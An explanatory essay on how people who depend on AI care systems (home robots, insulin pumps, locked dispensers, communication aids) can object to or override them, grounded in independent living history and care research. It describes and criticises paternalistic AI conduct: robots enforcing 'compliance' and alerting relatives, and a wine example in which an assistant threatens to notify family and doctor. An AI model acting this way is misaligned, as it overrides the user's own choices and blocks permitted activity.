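# Contestability for people who depend on AI systems for daily care

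## What it means to depend on a machine for daily care

Some disabled, ill and older people rely on a machine to eat, move, take medicine, see or speak. In many of these machines, software now controls when the machine acts and what it does, and the person using it will eventually disagree with it. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to object to what a system does and get it changed, stopped or reviewed. It matters most, and is hardest to provide, for dependent users, who need the system for a daily task and have no quick substitute. Work on this problem draws on care robotics, diabetes technology, law, and the independent living movement, in which disabled people claimed control over their own support.

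### A robot in Durham, New Hampshire

Brian and Brenda Marquis, both 59, share an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and has had a traumatic brain injury since a car crash in 2012. Brenda uses a motorized wheelchair and takes care of him. Several times a day, a wheeled robot they call Robbie rolls out of a hallway and Brian hears, "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no." When he says yes, the robot's screen switches to an exercise video. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the robot also prompts him about meals, water, medicine and his evening routine, and about washing once he has entered the bathroom. The full list, his "care protocol", hangs on the wall. A University of New Hampshire (UNH) laboratory runs the robot with federal research money.

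Brenda looked for a robot because she and Brian could not recruit enough home care workers. Both of them like it. Brian, who could not remember to wash his face, said it "just really kind of set me free almost". Brenda has regained hours each day and can leave the apartment for groceries or a game of mahjong.

If Brian does not want what the protocol prescribes, he can answer no. O'Brien does not report what happens then. When UNH won the grant, it announced plans for the robot to repeat an unheeded medication reminder a few times and then alert a caregiver elsewhere. UNH (2026) makes a stronger claim in a notice, saying that the robot has a system that "ensures that care recipients comply". In *Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging*, Arthanat, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier model with five other couples for one to six months.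 They added compliance checks for high-priority tasks, and they excluded couples in which the person receiving care was "non-compliant" or had a history of anger or aggression that put people or equipment at risk. One caregiver told them the robot was no use with a resistant person. Because the participants were likely to go along with the prompts, the results are weak evidence about disagreement.

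Before the robot arrived, somebody made a design choice about whether it would drop the matter when Brian said no, raise it again later or send a message to Brenda.

### The kinds of system

Robots that feed people or fetch things are the most visible kind. Fairman, Osal and colleagues describe Obi, a feeding robot now in its third generation, which lets a person with severe arm impairment choose each bite or drink through accessible switches. The Jaco arm mounts on a power wheelchair, and according to SCI BC's *Jaco Robotic Arm by Kinova*, the user steers it with a joystick, a head array or a sip-and-puff tube. In *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, ten of 14 people with the paralysing disease ALS used such an arm every day and the other four several times a week, mostly to handle objects, serve drinks, push buttons, scratch an itch or put on glasses. Disagreement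 between user and robot is rare while the user does all the steering, but it grows as the robot becomes more autonomous. The more autonomous feeding robots are still being tested. One of them, FEAST, uses a language model to turn spoken or typed preferences into changes in the robot's behaviour. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) summarises its home test, which lasted five days and involved two community researchers.

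Coaching and reminder robots like Robbie mostly talk. The simplest sit on a table. One is ElliQ, a companion robot that gives reminders and wellness check-ins, which UTMB (2026), a Texas university health system, was recruiting older adults to use in October 2026. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) put a robot that leads cognitive therapy into the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. Participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, a higher rate than is typical when caregivers lead, but family members often had to help start the sessions. Robots that drive around the home are further from the market. Robbie is a Stretch 4, which costs nearly $30,000. Its maker, Hello Robot, is not yet selling to individuals but offers them a place in a small pilot, according to its *Stretch Assist* page. The UNH software is a research prototype maintained by graduate students,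 the project's technical lead told Sanborn (2025) in *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*.

Automatic medication dispensers are simpler and have been on sale for years. A typical dispenser is a locked carousel that sounds an alarm at the set hour, releases the pills and notifies a relative if nobody takes them. Researchers are now adding graded help, from a general reminder to step-by-step guidance, although *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) tested its version with healthy adults and people involved in dementia care. Whether a dispenser is contestable depends on its lock, which protects against a double dose but also keeps a competent adult from bringing that evening's tablets along to a dinner.

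Automated insulin delivery serves people with diabetes, mainly type 1, in which the body makes little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin reads glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump on the body delivers it. In most systems the user still enters meals by hand. People wear these systems day and night, and much of the dosing happens while they sleep. Of the kinds of system discussed here, this one has the longest commercial record of making medical decisions at home without the user's prior approval.

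A blind person can point a phone or smart glasses at a letter, a medicine box or a street and hear an AI model describe it. Image description apps on phones are in everyday use. Ždanovič and Kubeková (2024), in a review for Europe's association of disability service providers, listed smart glasses among the tools held back by cost and poor infrastructure, though the glasses have spread since. Errors in these descriptions are especially hard to contest because a user who cannot see the medicine box may have no sign that the description is wrong.

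AI communication aids speak for people who cannot. The user selects letters, words or symbols by touch, switch or eye movement, and the device says them aloud. This technology is decades old and in daily use. Newer aids add language models that suggest whole phrases. This saves slow typists a lot of effort, but the device may say something the user would never have chosen. Implants that decode attempted speech from brain signals are still in clinical trials.

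People use general chat and voice assistants as care devices, although companies did not design them for that purpose. Ždanovič and Kubeková found that many disabled people run their lights and heating through a virtual assistant. Others have a chat assistant read their post, draft replies or explain a prescription. These products decline some requests, and the provider can change their behaviour overnight with an update that no user asked for.

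### Objecting, overriding, refusing

The Australian government has already adopted contestability as one of its voluntary AI ethics principles. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) summarises the principle, under which people should have "a timely process" to challenge the use or output of a system that significantly affects them. People who build AI systems seem to think about contestability less than about other duties. When Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency, contestability came up in 8 interviews, while reliability and safety came up in 19.

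Timeliness is a demanding requirement for contestability in daily care. A complaints office that answers within thirty days is quick enough to deal with a disputed invoice, but it can't help someone while a machine is feeding them soup that is too hot. Some laws give people a right to contest automated decisions, but contestability in daily care also has to include simpler means, such as a stop button that the user can reach.

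An override is a user action that immediately replaces the system's decision with the user's own, without needing anyone else's agreement. For example, a person whose insulin algorithm has cut delivery can override it by giving a dose by hand. An objection is broader and may only start a conversation. If a user tells the robot's engineers that the afternoon prompts come too early, that is an objection, and the prompts continue until an engineer acts.

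A refusal is when the system declines to do some or all of what the user asked. A dispenser refuses outright if the user asks for the evening pills at noon and it keeps them locked. A robot arm refuses in part if it brings the cup near but stops short of the user's mouth. When Brian says no to the exercise video, that is an objection. Using separate words helps because a person turning down help needs a very different justification from a machine withholding it.

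Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, against their will, for their own good. A feeding arm that halts because a child has reached across the table is not paternalistic, because it interferes with the meal for the child's sake. Nor is a reminder that the user asked for, because it is not against their will. Disabled people know paternalism well from human helpers. In *Disability Community Has Long Wrestled with 'Helpful' Technologies*, Short, a disabled roboticist at Tufts University, recalls that wheelchair users have put spikes on their chairs' handles to stop people from pushing them unasked. In Short's own work on robot arms, software guesses what the user is trying to do and moves the arm accordingly. Short's group found that users quickly noticed this help, worked out what it was doing and tried to steer it towards what they wanted, although earlier researchers had assumed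 that people would ignore it. People therefore contest automated help even when nobody has given them a way to do so.

### What the disagreement is about

A user can object to a single action, such as an exercise prompt at three o'clock, or to a standing setting, such as the rule that produces a prompt every afternoon. They can also object to using the system at all, such as having a robot with cameras and sensors in the apartment.

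Sanborn reports that one man in the UNH pilot welcomed a daily reminder to wear the right shoes for his walk but later found it intrusive. He knew he could manage, and the reminder made him feel less independent. A button to dismiss each reminder would have helped him little, because another would arrive the next day. He needed somebody to remove the rule that triggered them. Once he no longer wanted the reminder, it became paternalistic, an interference for his own good, even though the software had not changed.

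Settings also determine how a machine addresses someone and what it may observe. A participant in the interviews for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) thought a robot should know whether a person "likes being told or asked". Caregivers in the study by Arthanat and colleagues would not accept cameras in bedrooms and bathrooms, so the team fitted motion and door sensors there instead. Those caregivers had monthly interviews with a researcher and a team that could change the system in response, but people who buy a finished product rarely have either.

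In practice, someone other than the person receiving care often decides whether to use the system. It was Brenda who wrote to the university. In the five-couple study, both partners signed consent forms, and people who had difficulty with the written text gave their assent, but caregivers set the goals, in consultation with their partners, and scored the progress. Seven of those interviewed for *Stakeholder Insights* said that a caregiver's tolerance strongly influences whether a household adopts, keeps or abandons a system. Agreement at the start doesn't settle the question either, because dementia progresses and people's opinions of their robots change.

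Designers can mistake one kind of objection for another. If Brian declined the exercise video ten days in a row, it would most likely be because he disliked the schedule or the exercises. A robot that logged ten separate acts of non-compliance would fail to record that objection.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways people respond when a firm or organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, as when a customer buys elsewhere or a member resigns. Or they can use voice, which means complaining, arguing or protesting to get the thing changed. Exit takes little effort, but the firm learns little from it except that sales are falling. Using voice takes time and nerve, but it gives the firm information about what is wrong.

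Hirschman was most interested in how exit and voice interact. When leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organization stops hearing their complaints. People who cannot leave have only voice to rely on. Yet voice is most effective when the person complaining could credibly leave, because managers listen to customers they might lose. A dependent user therefore needs voice more than other customers do but has less leverage to make it effective.

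Someone who stops using a system they rely on every day has to switch to another system, find a human helper or go without, so leaving is harder than giving up a music app. Brenda could send Robbie back, but she would then have to take up the hours of prompting again, in a state where she has already failed to find enough help. Keith, one of the users whom Hello Robot quotes, can move only his head, his neck and, to a limited degree, his shoulders. *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living*, the protocol for a trial that began recruiting in 2025, cites earlier work in which the Jaco robot arm saved about 1.3 hours a day for 31 of 34 users, which gives some idea of how much time a human replacement would have to supply. Insulin pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a person with type 1 diabetes who takes one off and does not inject instead can become dangerously ill within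 hours.

Dependence varies with the task and the time of day. Wheelchair users in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* said they might try the arm first when alone and turn to a caregiver when time was short. They can stop using the arm while the caregiver is in the house, but not after the caregiver goes home. Ždanovič and Kubeková worry about over-reliance and recommend that services keep up people's skills outside the technology, which would help people remain able to stop using it. This is good advice for people who have a skill to keep, but it doesn't help someone who cannot lift his arms.

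Unlike Hirschman's customer, the user of a care system may not be its buyer. A relative, an insurer or a public agency may buy it instead, so the maker may worry about losing a buyer who has never used the system. The user's objection must then have an effect without any threat to take business elsewhere. If the objection is to a standing setting, or to the use of the system at all, that requires a person with the power to change it and a duty to answer.

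It requires an override for a single action, which gives the user a limited way to refuse. Brian may be unable to stop relying on the robot, but he can still get out of an exercise session if the robot is designed to accept his refusal. He has to refuse again every afternoon, though, and the schedule won't change unless someone keeps track of his refusals and acts on them.

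## What independent living asks of an assistant

Residents of hospitals and care homes in the 1960s also lived by schedules set by other people. Some of them decided the problem was that other people controlled their help. They began to hire, train and dismiss their own assistants, and the movement they started worked out in detail what a person may expect of a helper.

### How the movement arose

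Ed Roberts, paralysed from the neck down by polio as a teenager, enrolled at the University of California in Berkeley in 1962. He and the other physically disabled students lived in the campus hospital. In the autumn of 1969, eleven disabled students took a course on moving from institutional care to independence, taught by a graduate student who also lived in the hospital. They first planned a halfway house, but within weeks they decided on a community services centre that disabled people would help to create. The Center for Independent Living opened in Berkeley in 1972. Roberts directed it and later, as head of rehabilitation for the state, built more centres across California.

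The movement in Britain grew out of residential homes. Tarrant (2022), in *Independent Living as a Counter-Narrative*, describes how residents of Le Court, a home in Hampshire, negotiated with the local authorities that were paying for their places. The authorities agreed to give them cash instead. The residents moved into their own flats and houses and used the money to employ personal assistants, who worked to their instructions. Britain's present system of direct payments descends from those agreements.

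Outsiders often misunderstand what these activists meant by independence. Teodor Mladenov, an academic who worked at a centre for independent living in Sofia, remembers a colleague asking how people could be independent when they obviously depended on others every day. In *To sit under the rain*, Mladenov answers that independence means having support that gives you choice and control over your daily life, such as an assistant who helps you dress in the clothes you want, in the way you want. Non-disabled people rely on home deliveries and buses without anyone calling them dependent. Roberts made the same point in 1977, writing that even the most severely disabled person might need "all kinds of help" and still be in control.

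This definition changes what counts as success for a machine. Suppose a feeding robot lets a man eat with nobody else in the room, but at a pace and in an order that his therapist chose. He gets less human help than before but is no more independent. A woman who likes her sister to feed her, and uses the robot only on evenings when her sister is out, is independent if she chose that arrangement herself.

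Mladenov also distinguishes personal assistance from home care, two services that many European governments confuse. In home care, the provider chooses the staff, who come on a schedule to do predefined tasks, whereas in personal assistance the disabled person chooses the assistant and decides what they do and when. A robot that follows a care protocol posted on the wall therefore looks more like home care, even if the household likes it.

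### Article 19 and the details of a day

The movement's principle entered international law in 2006 with the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*. In Article 19, states recognise the equal right of disabled people to live in the community, "with choices equal to others". They promise to ensure that disabled people can choose where and with whom they live, get support at home, including personal assistance, and use the same public services as everyone else. Article 20, on mobility, requires states to help disabled people get assistive technologies at an affordable cost and to make it easier for them to move about "in the manner and at the time of their choice".

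In *General comment No. 5 (2017) on living independently*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained what Article 19 means in daily life. It defines independent living as having all the means necessary to exercise choice and control over one's life and make all decisions about it. Its examples are small decisions, such as whether to sleep in, what to eat, and whether to keep a pet or put candles on the table. A government may not deny anyone this right because of how much support they need.

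The committee's list of what makes a place an institution is relevant to anyone putting automation into a home. A home of any size, even a person's own, counts as an institution if it has enough of the listed features, which include a rigid routine imposed regardless of the person's wishes, a lack of control over day-to-day decisions, supervision, and a paternalistic approach to providing the service. An apartment where software sets a fixed bedtime, monitors the bathroom door and reports lapses to a relative would have several of these features, even if the tenant lived alone and had a front door key.

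In the committee's account of personal assistance, the disabled person controls the money, recruits, trains and supervises the assistants, and decides how, when and where they work. Someone who finds this a burden can contract out the employer's duties and choose how much control to keep, but remains the one "to whom any inquiries must be directed". People can exercise this control through supported decision-making, in which others help them reach and express their own decision. Those who communicate by facial expression, posture or sounds must get the support they need to make their choices known. All of this rests on Article 12 of the Convention, under which disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others.

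This has limited legal force for machines. The committee defines personal assistance as human support, so a government that replaced assistants with robots could not call the result personal assistance. The Convention binds states and places no direct duties on manufacturers, and the United States, where Brian and Brenda live, has signed it but not ratified it. However, the committee tells states to stop service providers and relatives from undermining the right, and national laws that do this could also cover the makers of care systems. Until they do, designers can voluntarily follow the general comment as a detailed standard.

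### The dignity of risk

Being in charge of one's day includes being able to do unwise things. Robert Perske, an American chaplain who had worked with people with intellectual disabilities, gave this idea its lasting name, "the dignity of risk", in a 1972 essay that drew on visits to services in Scandinavia. Perske argued that overprotection strips people of dignity, even when it looks kind, because taking ordinary chances is part of a normal life. In 1986 the British activist Simon Brisenden made the demand for disabled people generally, asking in a passage that Tarrant quotes for a way of living that "confronts all the options and risks throughout life". Both were answering a belief, which a later United Nations study found in many countries, that disabled people cannot make sound decisions and so society must protect them.

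Mladenov gives an example of what people can lose when they are protected in this way. Borislav Vachkov, who used the Sofia centre's assistance programme, was out in the city one summer when it began to rain hard, and he sat in the rain, delighted. Without the programme, he said, "I would not even be able to get wet by the rain." Vanya Pandieva, another user and the programme's coordinator, used the same scene to ask whether an assistant should shield a user who wants to be out in the rain or leave them there. She had noticed that assistants tended towards "a rather possessive, proprietary kind of care".

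The principle covers only risks that the person knows about and that fall mainly on that person. Someone who does not know the soup is scalding has not chosen to risk a burn, and an assistant who warns them is giving them information they need in order to choose.

### When users hold the budget

Critics of user control predicted neglect and injury. Researchers in the United States tested that prediction on a large scale in a Medicaid programme called Cash and Counseling. Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for help with tasks such as washing and dressing. Home care agencies normally supplied that help, and according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, this gave people few choices about how and when they received it.

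Between December 1998 and July 2002, the Cash and Counseling programme enrolled eligible adults in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey who were interested in directing their own care. It randomly assigned them either to receive an allowance and direct their own services or to rely on Medicaid services as usual (Carlson, Foster and colleagues, 2007, *Effects of Cash and Counseling on Personal Care and Well-Being*). People with the allowance could use it to hire whomever they liked, including relatives, and to pay for care supplies, equipment or changes to the home. A counsellor helped them manage the budget.

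People who directed their own care had significantly fewer unmet needs and were more satisfied, at a comparable cost to Medicaid, according to a summary in *Meeting the demographic challenges ahead*. They did no worse on disability-related adverse events, health problems or general health. Workers in consumer-directed programmes also tend to report stress and satisfaction levels at least as good as those of agency workers.

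Later studies show a similar pattern. *The effects of Direct Payments on the well-being of older adults*, an analysis of 568 older people in England, compared those who received cash with similar people whose services others managed. Cash lowered the chance of having an unmet need by 20 percentage points, but depression and quality of life did not differ significantly. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities*, a systematic review, includes a study in which people who directed their own care rated it higher on four of five measures of satisfaction. Another study in the review found that personal budgets made no significant difference to how healthy people felt. On this evidence, control over help makes it meet people's needs better but does not measurably change their health.

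*Unmet Needs in Self-Directed HCBS Programs* (Mahoney, Mahoney and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 76 case studies of participants and found significant unmet needs despite the allowance, including health problems, unsuitable surroundings and family caregivers who needed relief. The model still spread, and by 2019 more than 1.1 million people in the United States were managing their own services, according to *Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services* (Mahoney and Putnam, 2019).

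None of this research compared different ways of running a machine, and the trials changed several things at once. The allowance gave people control, but it also let them pay relatives and buy equipment. *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being* (Dale, Foster and colleagues, 2005) reports that the allowance had a sizable effect on how many people received any paid care in Arkansas and New Jersey. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from getting help where there had been none. The participants were volunteers, and all three states checked that they, or a representative acting for them, could handle the money. Where a representative ran the budget, the care could be directed by a relative, such as a daughter, rather than by the person receiving it.

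The trials are most useful for answering the common argument that manufacturers should lock a setting because users would hurt themselves. That is a factual claim, and when researchers tested the corresponding claim about human care, they found no such harm on average. Averages can hide injuries to a few people, though, and a wrong insulin dose does damage faster than a badly chosen home help. A direct test would give two groups the same device, with users controlling their own settings in one group and a carer or clinician controlling them in the other, and count unmet needs and injuries in both.

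### Dependency, interdependence and sovereignty

Some philosophers and activists who share the movement's dislike of institutions think independence is the wrong word for what people need. The best known is Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe intellectual disabilities and needs lifelong care. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Kittay argued that dependency is a normal part of every human life, and that a just society has to support the people who give care as well as those who receive it. In later work, she worried that praising independence makes assistants invisible, treating them as mere instruments of someone else's will, and makes people who cannot direct their own care look like failures.

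The movement has a fair answer to part of this, because it never defined independence as doing without help. From the late 1980s Roberts worked with parents of children with intellectual disabilities and readily applied the idea to those children. The UN committee also insists that the right covers everyone regardless of intellectual capacity. But supported decision-making needs some expression of will to support. The carers of a person like Sesha must interpret a great deal, and the committee's general comments don't remove that difficulty.

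Kittay's argument about care workers applies differently to a machine. A robot has no interests that its user could neglect, so nobody wrongs it by treating it as an instrument. Other people in the home still have interests. Brenda needs relief from the prompting, as did some family caregivers in Cash and Counseling, and Brian's authority over his own day doesn't settle how much work she owes him.

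Mike Oliver, who was part of the movement, developed the "social model", in which society's barriers disable people with impairments. He came to think that free-market politics had hijacked independent living and turned it into a demand for self-sufficiency. Griffiths (2023), in *Declare Independence*, accepts that this can happen but replies that activists always meant independence with sufficient support, and that governments' misuse of the idea is no reason to give it up. A public agency could misuse it by installing a care robot, declaring the user independent and cutting the human assistant's hours.

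The independent living movement's own view of AI contains some of this tension. The European Network on Independent Living (ENIL) ran a small study in early 2024, with 16 survey responses and a discussion among 10 disabled people. ENIL's *Artificial intelligence and independent living* describes the promise of AI largely as "reducing human intermediaries", for instance in working household appliances or reading documents. A blind man who no longer needs a neighbour to read out his bank letters gains privacy and time. His situation would be different if the council had withdrawn his paid reader because he owned a phone.

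In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018), Bennett, Brady and Branham proposed that designers think about interdependence as well as independence. They see access as something people create together, and they point out that disabled people's contributions to it often go unnoticed. They offered this as "one possible orientation to, not a prescription for" design, so it gives designers no way to tell when working together is better than working alone. There is also reason to keep the word "independence". According to a 2020 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, everybody is interdependent, but disabled and old people have had to argue for independence because laws and customs denied them full citizenship. Carers can also use interdependence to justify taking over, by saying that we all need each other.

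Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, try to settle this dispute by asking who sets the terms. They analysed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology, drawn from a larger set of 605 that appeared between 2011 and mid-2025. Researchers in these papers, they found, often wrote "autonomy" when they meant doing things alone. One team had built a smartwatch system to make children more autonomous, and it reduced the parents' involvement even when the children preferred to share the job with them. Jang and colleagues propose "relational sovereignty" as the aim instead, by which they mean a disabled person's recognised authority to choose between acting alone and acting with others, and to set the conditions. They arrange the possibilities in a grid, which looks like this with examples from the papers they read:

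| | Others set the terms | The disabled person sets the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | People who do not speak in social virtual reality, isolated by platforms designed around voice | People with chronic illness who can withdraw to rest without losing later support |
| Acting with others | Families who must satisfy an insurer's demands for evidence before a child gets a device | People who stutter, using meeting tools they helped design that hold their turn to speak |

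On this view, a person is dependent when they don't get to decide, even if they are alone with a machine. The remedy is to give them the decision, whether or not other people are involved. Designers would then ask whether the person gets to decide, instead of whether they can do the task.

This is close to what Mladenov means by independence, so the new word partly relabels an old idea. Jang and colleagues add two useful demands. First, the people, companies and institutions around the user have to uphold the user's decisions, so a preference menu is not enough if the next update erases the settings. Second, the user decides what counts as success. A team that scores a coaching robot by completed prompts counts an afternoon's rest as a failure, even though the user may not.

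The theory rests on an interpretation of 90 papers, all from English-language computing venues. The first author chose them and favoured those with the most to offer on independence and interdependence, so the tension between the two is to be expected. Jang and colleagues did not test whether systems designed for sovereignty leave anyone better off.

*AI and disabled people's independent living* (2025) offers a framework for AI in particular, combining the movement's ideas with a review of recent literature. It lists three ways AI could help. AI could make technical assistance mainstream, so that using it no longer marks a person out. It could affirm "human-machine hybridity", meaning roughly that a life lived partly through machines is an ordinary human life. It could also make everyone's interdependence easier to see. The dangers are an overvaluing of self-sufficiency, algorithmic injustice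 and "techno-fetishism", which might be glossed as faith in gadgets where a ramp, a law or a paid assistant would do more. The benefits depend on dealing with these dangers. The framework describes what could happen but doesn't estimate how often it does. It is more useful to a ministry or a funder than to an engineer deciding what a particular machine should do when its user says no.

### Four working rules

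For that engineer, an employer's relationship with a hired assistant is a better guide, and it yields four rules. The user directs the task, decides how the helper does it, may take ordinary risks, and may dismiss the helper. The first two restate the UN committee's description of personal assistance, the third comes from Perske and Brisenden, and the fourth made the residents of Le Court employers instead of patients. Each rule needs adjusting because a machine differs from an employee in several ways.

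Directing the task is simple with a human assistant because the assistant answers to one employer. With a machine, whoever holds the administrator's password may have control, and so may the manufacturer. So the rule has to cover standing settings as well as single actions. The user must be able to see the schedule or target the machine follows, and change it or have it changed. Questions should also go to the user first. If the user ignores a reminder, a robot should ask the user about it rather than message a relative, unless the user has arranged for the relative to be contacted.

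Nobody can direct everything an assistant does, and a person with diabetes cannot direct an insulin pump while asleep. The committee's answer for human assistance, that people choose how much control to keep, also works for devices. The person can choose the pump's glucose target and which alarms may wake them. People who speak with difficulty are worse off with a machine than with a human assistant, who learns over months that a certain look means "stop". A device responds only to the signals its designers built it to detect.

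A machine could most easily improve on a person in the way it gives help. It does not take offence when corrected or feel possessive about holding the umbrella. Pandieva asked how people who have been taught to be helpless can tell someone else to do a thing "in the way that I want", and some of them may find it easier to tell a device. But a machine offers only the variations its designers thought of, whereas an employer can show a new human assistant how she likes her hair washed. The machine's makers therefore have to find out from disabled users which variations matter before they fix the design.

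The user's control over how help is given includes deciding what the machine records and who receives it, just as an employer may tell a human assistant to keep quiet about what happens in the house. Unlike a human assistant, who forgets most of what they see and goes home, a machine can record all day and send the record elsewhere. Participants in ENIL's study were sceptical of tools that collect vast amounts of data.

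The rule about ordinary risks is the hardest to transfer. In an example from a post on Oxford's Uehiro blog, a person goes to the kitchen for a glass of wine and gets a smartwatch warning from a digital assistant, which advises putting the wine back and going to bed, or else it will notify the family and the doctor. The post then raises the question of whether we would feel differently if the person were eighty. Under the rule, age makes no difference. The assistant may warn a user who wants warnings, but it may not make the threat, which would soon get a hired assistant fired.

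Wine is an easy case because everyone knows what risks other adults take with it. Most people never take insulin, so the fairer comparison is with someone who does the same task by hand. People with diabetes who inject themselves choose their own doses every day and sometimes get them wrong. This is an ordinary risk for them, and a machine that blocked every departure from its calculated dose would take away a freedom they had before. The comparison must exclude the risks that the machine adds. A user who chooses to eat crisps despite a swallowing problem has accepted the risk of choking on them, but not the risk that a feeding robot will misjudge the distance to his mouth.

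A human assistant can tell when something is off, for example when an employer who always takes two sugars asks for ten and doesn't seem to know what day it is. AI systems are worse at recognizing this. Their makers could also be sued over what happens in any one of thousands of homes, which gives them a reason to set the same cautious limit in all of them. That caution may be right for some functions, but the maker should have to justify it for each one, and a user's disability alone is not a justification.

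The other three rules depend on the user's power to dismiss an assistant, because an assistant who ignores instructions can lose the job. Dismissing a robot is easier in one respect, because nobody loses their income. It is otherwise harder for a user who depends on the robot, and sensors may keep recording after the user has stopped cooperating. The maker can also end the arrangement. A speaker in InterAccess' *Terra Firma* mentions a bionic-eye company that failed and left its users without sight, and another firm that moved on to other products and left people with unusable cochlear implants.

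An employer can ask an assistant to leave the room for an hour without ending the job. Designers can let users do the same with a machine, with its sensors off and no report to anyone. Permanent dismissal depends more on whoever pays. In Cash and Counseling, the allowance belonged to the disabled person, who could dismiss a worker and use the money to hire another. If a funder pays only for a device, a user who sends it back loses the help it provided.

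## Working out what the user loses if the system stops

A user can send a machine away or refuse its help only if she can manage without it for a while. How long she can manage depends on the task, and the machine's price is a poor guide. *Depending on Independence* (Fussenegger and Spiel, 2022) lists everything that Fussenegger, who has a high spinal cord injury, uses on a typical day, from holding bars and eating aids to voice recognition and smart thermostats. If any of them fails, he loses some basic activity, and an eating aid can matter as much as a sophisticated digital system. Whoever buys or prescribes a care system should therefore go through the user's day with her, task by task, before the machine arrives.

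### Five questions for each task

Health researchers already grade dependence, though usually for the whole person. Isaacs and Neville's interval measure, which *Is late-life dependency increasing or not?* uses, grades people by how long they can go between needing help. *Capability and dependency in the Newcastle 85+ cohort study* reports its four grades for 810 very old people: 41% were independent, 39% needed help less than daily, 12% needed it at regular times each day, and 8% needed it at any time of day or night.

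From this, a planner can estimate roughly how often a substitute would have to come, but not how long the person could wait if nobody came. A man who needs his breakfast made and a man who needs his insulin injected get the same grade. The more detailed Northwick Park scale, which *Service Use and Costs for People with Long-Term Neurological Conditions* describes, records how long each daily task takes and how many helpers it needs, then converts the answers into weekly hours of care. Those hours are a fair estimate of the human help needed to replace a machine.

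An assessor still needs answers to five questions about each task:

1. How long would it take for a substitute to arrive?
2. What harm would come to the user in that time?
3. Can the user physically stop the machine, or get the task done without it?
4. Who owns the machine, and who pays for it?
5. What would the user and her helpers have to learn, and what would they have to set up, before a replacement worked?

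The wait begins when the machine stops, which may be well before anyone calls for help. It includes the time it takes to notice the failure and reach a helper, and the time the helper needs to travel and work out what to do. Assessors should use waits that people have actually experienced, because promised waits can be wrong. *We're Not Asking for Luxury; We're Asking for Mobility!* (Noelting, 2026) reports a conversation among American wheelchair users about repair delays and a shortage of technicians. One of them, Mary, replied "You were literally just here" when she was told there was nobody in her area.

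To judge the harm, the assessor compares how long the user would wait for help with how long she can safely go without the task. Suppose her skin starts to suffer after two hours in one position and the carers take three hours to come. The household can close the one-hour gap by getting help sooner or by making her safe for longer, perhaps with a better mattress. The harm also depends on where she is when the system stops. Science Friday describes how Barbara Campbell, a blind woman, was about to go down the stairs in a New York subway station at rush hour when her retinal implant shut down. The same fault would have been much less dangerous if she had been in an armchair at home.

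The user should demonstrate that they can both stop the machine and manage without it, because these are separate abilities. Many powered wheelchairs have a lever that disengages the motors so that someone can push the chair, but the person in the chair often cannot reach it. Skills also fade. Fussenegger had worked hard to learn to move between wheelchair and bed, then got a device that made the transfer easier by holding the wheelchair in place. He gradually lost the ability to transfer without it, and found out only when the device broke. If an assessor had asked him a year earlier whether he could manage alone, he would have sincerely but wrongly said yes. The test needs repeating every few months, with the machine switched off and a helper standing by.

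Who owns the system determines who may order a repair, lend a spare or end the service. How long the Marquises can keep their robot, for example, depends partly on a research grant. If an insurer pays, the assessment should also include the time it takes to approve a replacement, because a neighbour who may be able to cover for a broken robot arm for an afternoon can't do it for four months.

A replacement is only useful if it fits the user. According to *Feldner Provides Expertise, Perspective on "Smart" Wheelchairs* (2026), from CREATE, a research centre at the University of Washington, smart wheelchairs now start at about $3,300, but buyers cannot readily customise them for diverse needs. DREDF, an American disability rights organisation, counts custom cushions, reclining functions and seat elevation among the accessories that wheelchair users often need. Someone who needs all of them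 could get the cheaper chair within days and still be unable to sit in it safely.

### Alone from 9:00 to 16:00

This invented example shows how the questions work. A woman with multiple sclerosis has weak arms and poor sight. Her assistant leaves at 9:00 and the next one comes at 16:00. A neighbour with a door key can be there in 30 minutes but cannot lift her. An on-call service can get two carers to her in about three hours. She lies down late in the morning. In each row, one system fails at 11:00 while everything else, including her phone, still works.

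| Task and system (illustrative) | Substitute and wait | Harm in that time | Stop or bypass | Owner and payer | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking: robot arm | Neighbour, 30 minutes | Thirst | Can stop it; can bypass it if a bottle with a long straw is in reach | Insurer | Weeks of practice with a new arm |
| Transfer from bed: powered transfer aid | Two carers, 3 hours | Sore skin, no toilet, no way out in a fire | Can stop it; cannot get up without it | Local council | Fitting at the bedside; training for her and the carers |
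| Medication: locked dispenser, noon tablet for spasms | Assistant with the key, 5 hours | Painful spasms in the afternoon | Can silence it; cannot open it | She rents it | An hour to load and program |
| Reading post: phone app | Assistant, 5 hours | Usually none | Can leave the letter until 16:00 | She owns the phone; a company runs the app | An evening with a new app |

The transfer aid is the urgent problem, and no cheap gadget solves it. The woman could move her rest to a time when somebody is there, or the council could pay for a faster response. The dispenser has one of the longest waits, which is avoidable, because the neighbour could give her a tablet within half an hour if the neighbour had the key. Whether the neighbour should have it depends on why the dispenser is locked and on what the woman wants, but somebody ought to decide that before the machine jams. A different drug would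 completely change the dispenser's row in the table, so a pharmacist should check the harm listed there.

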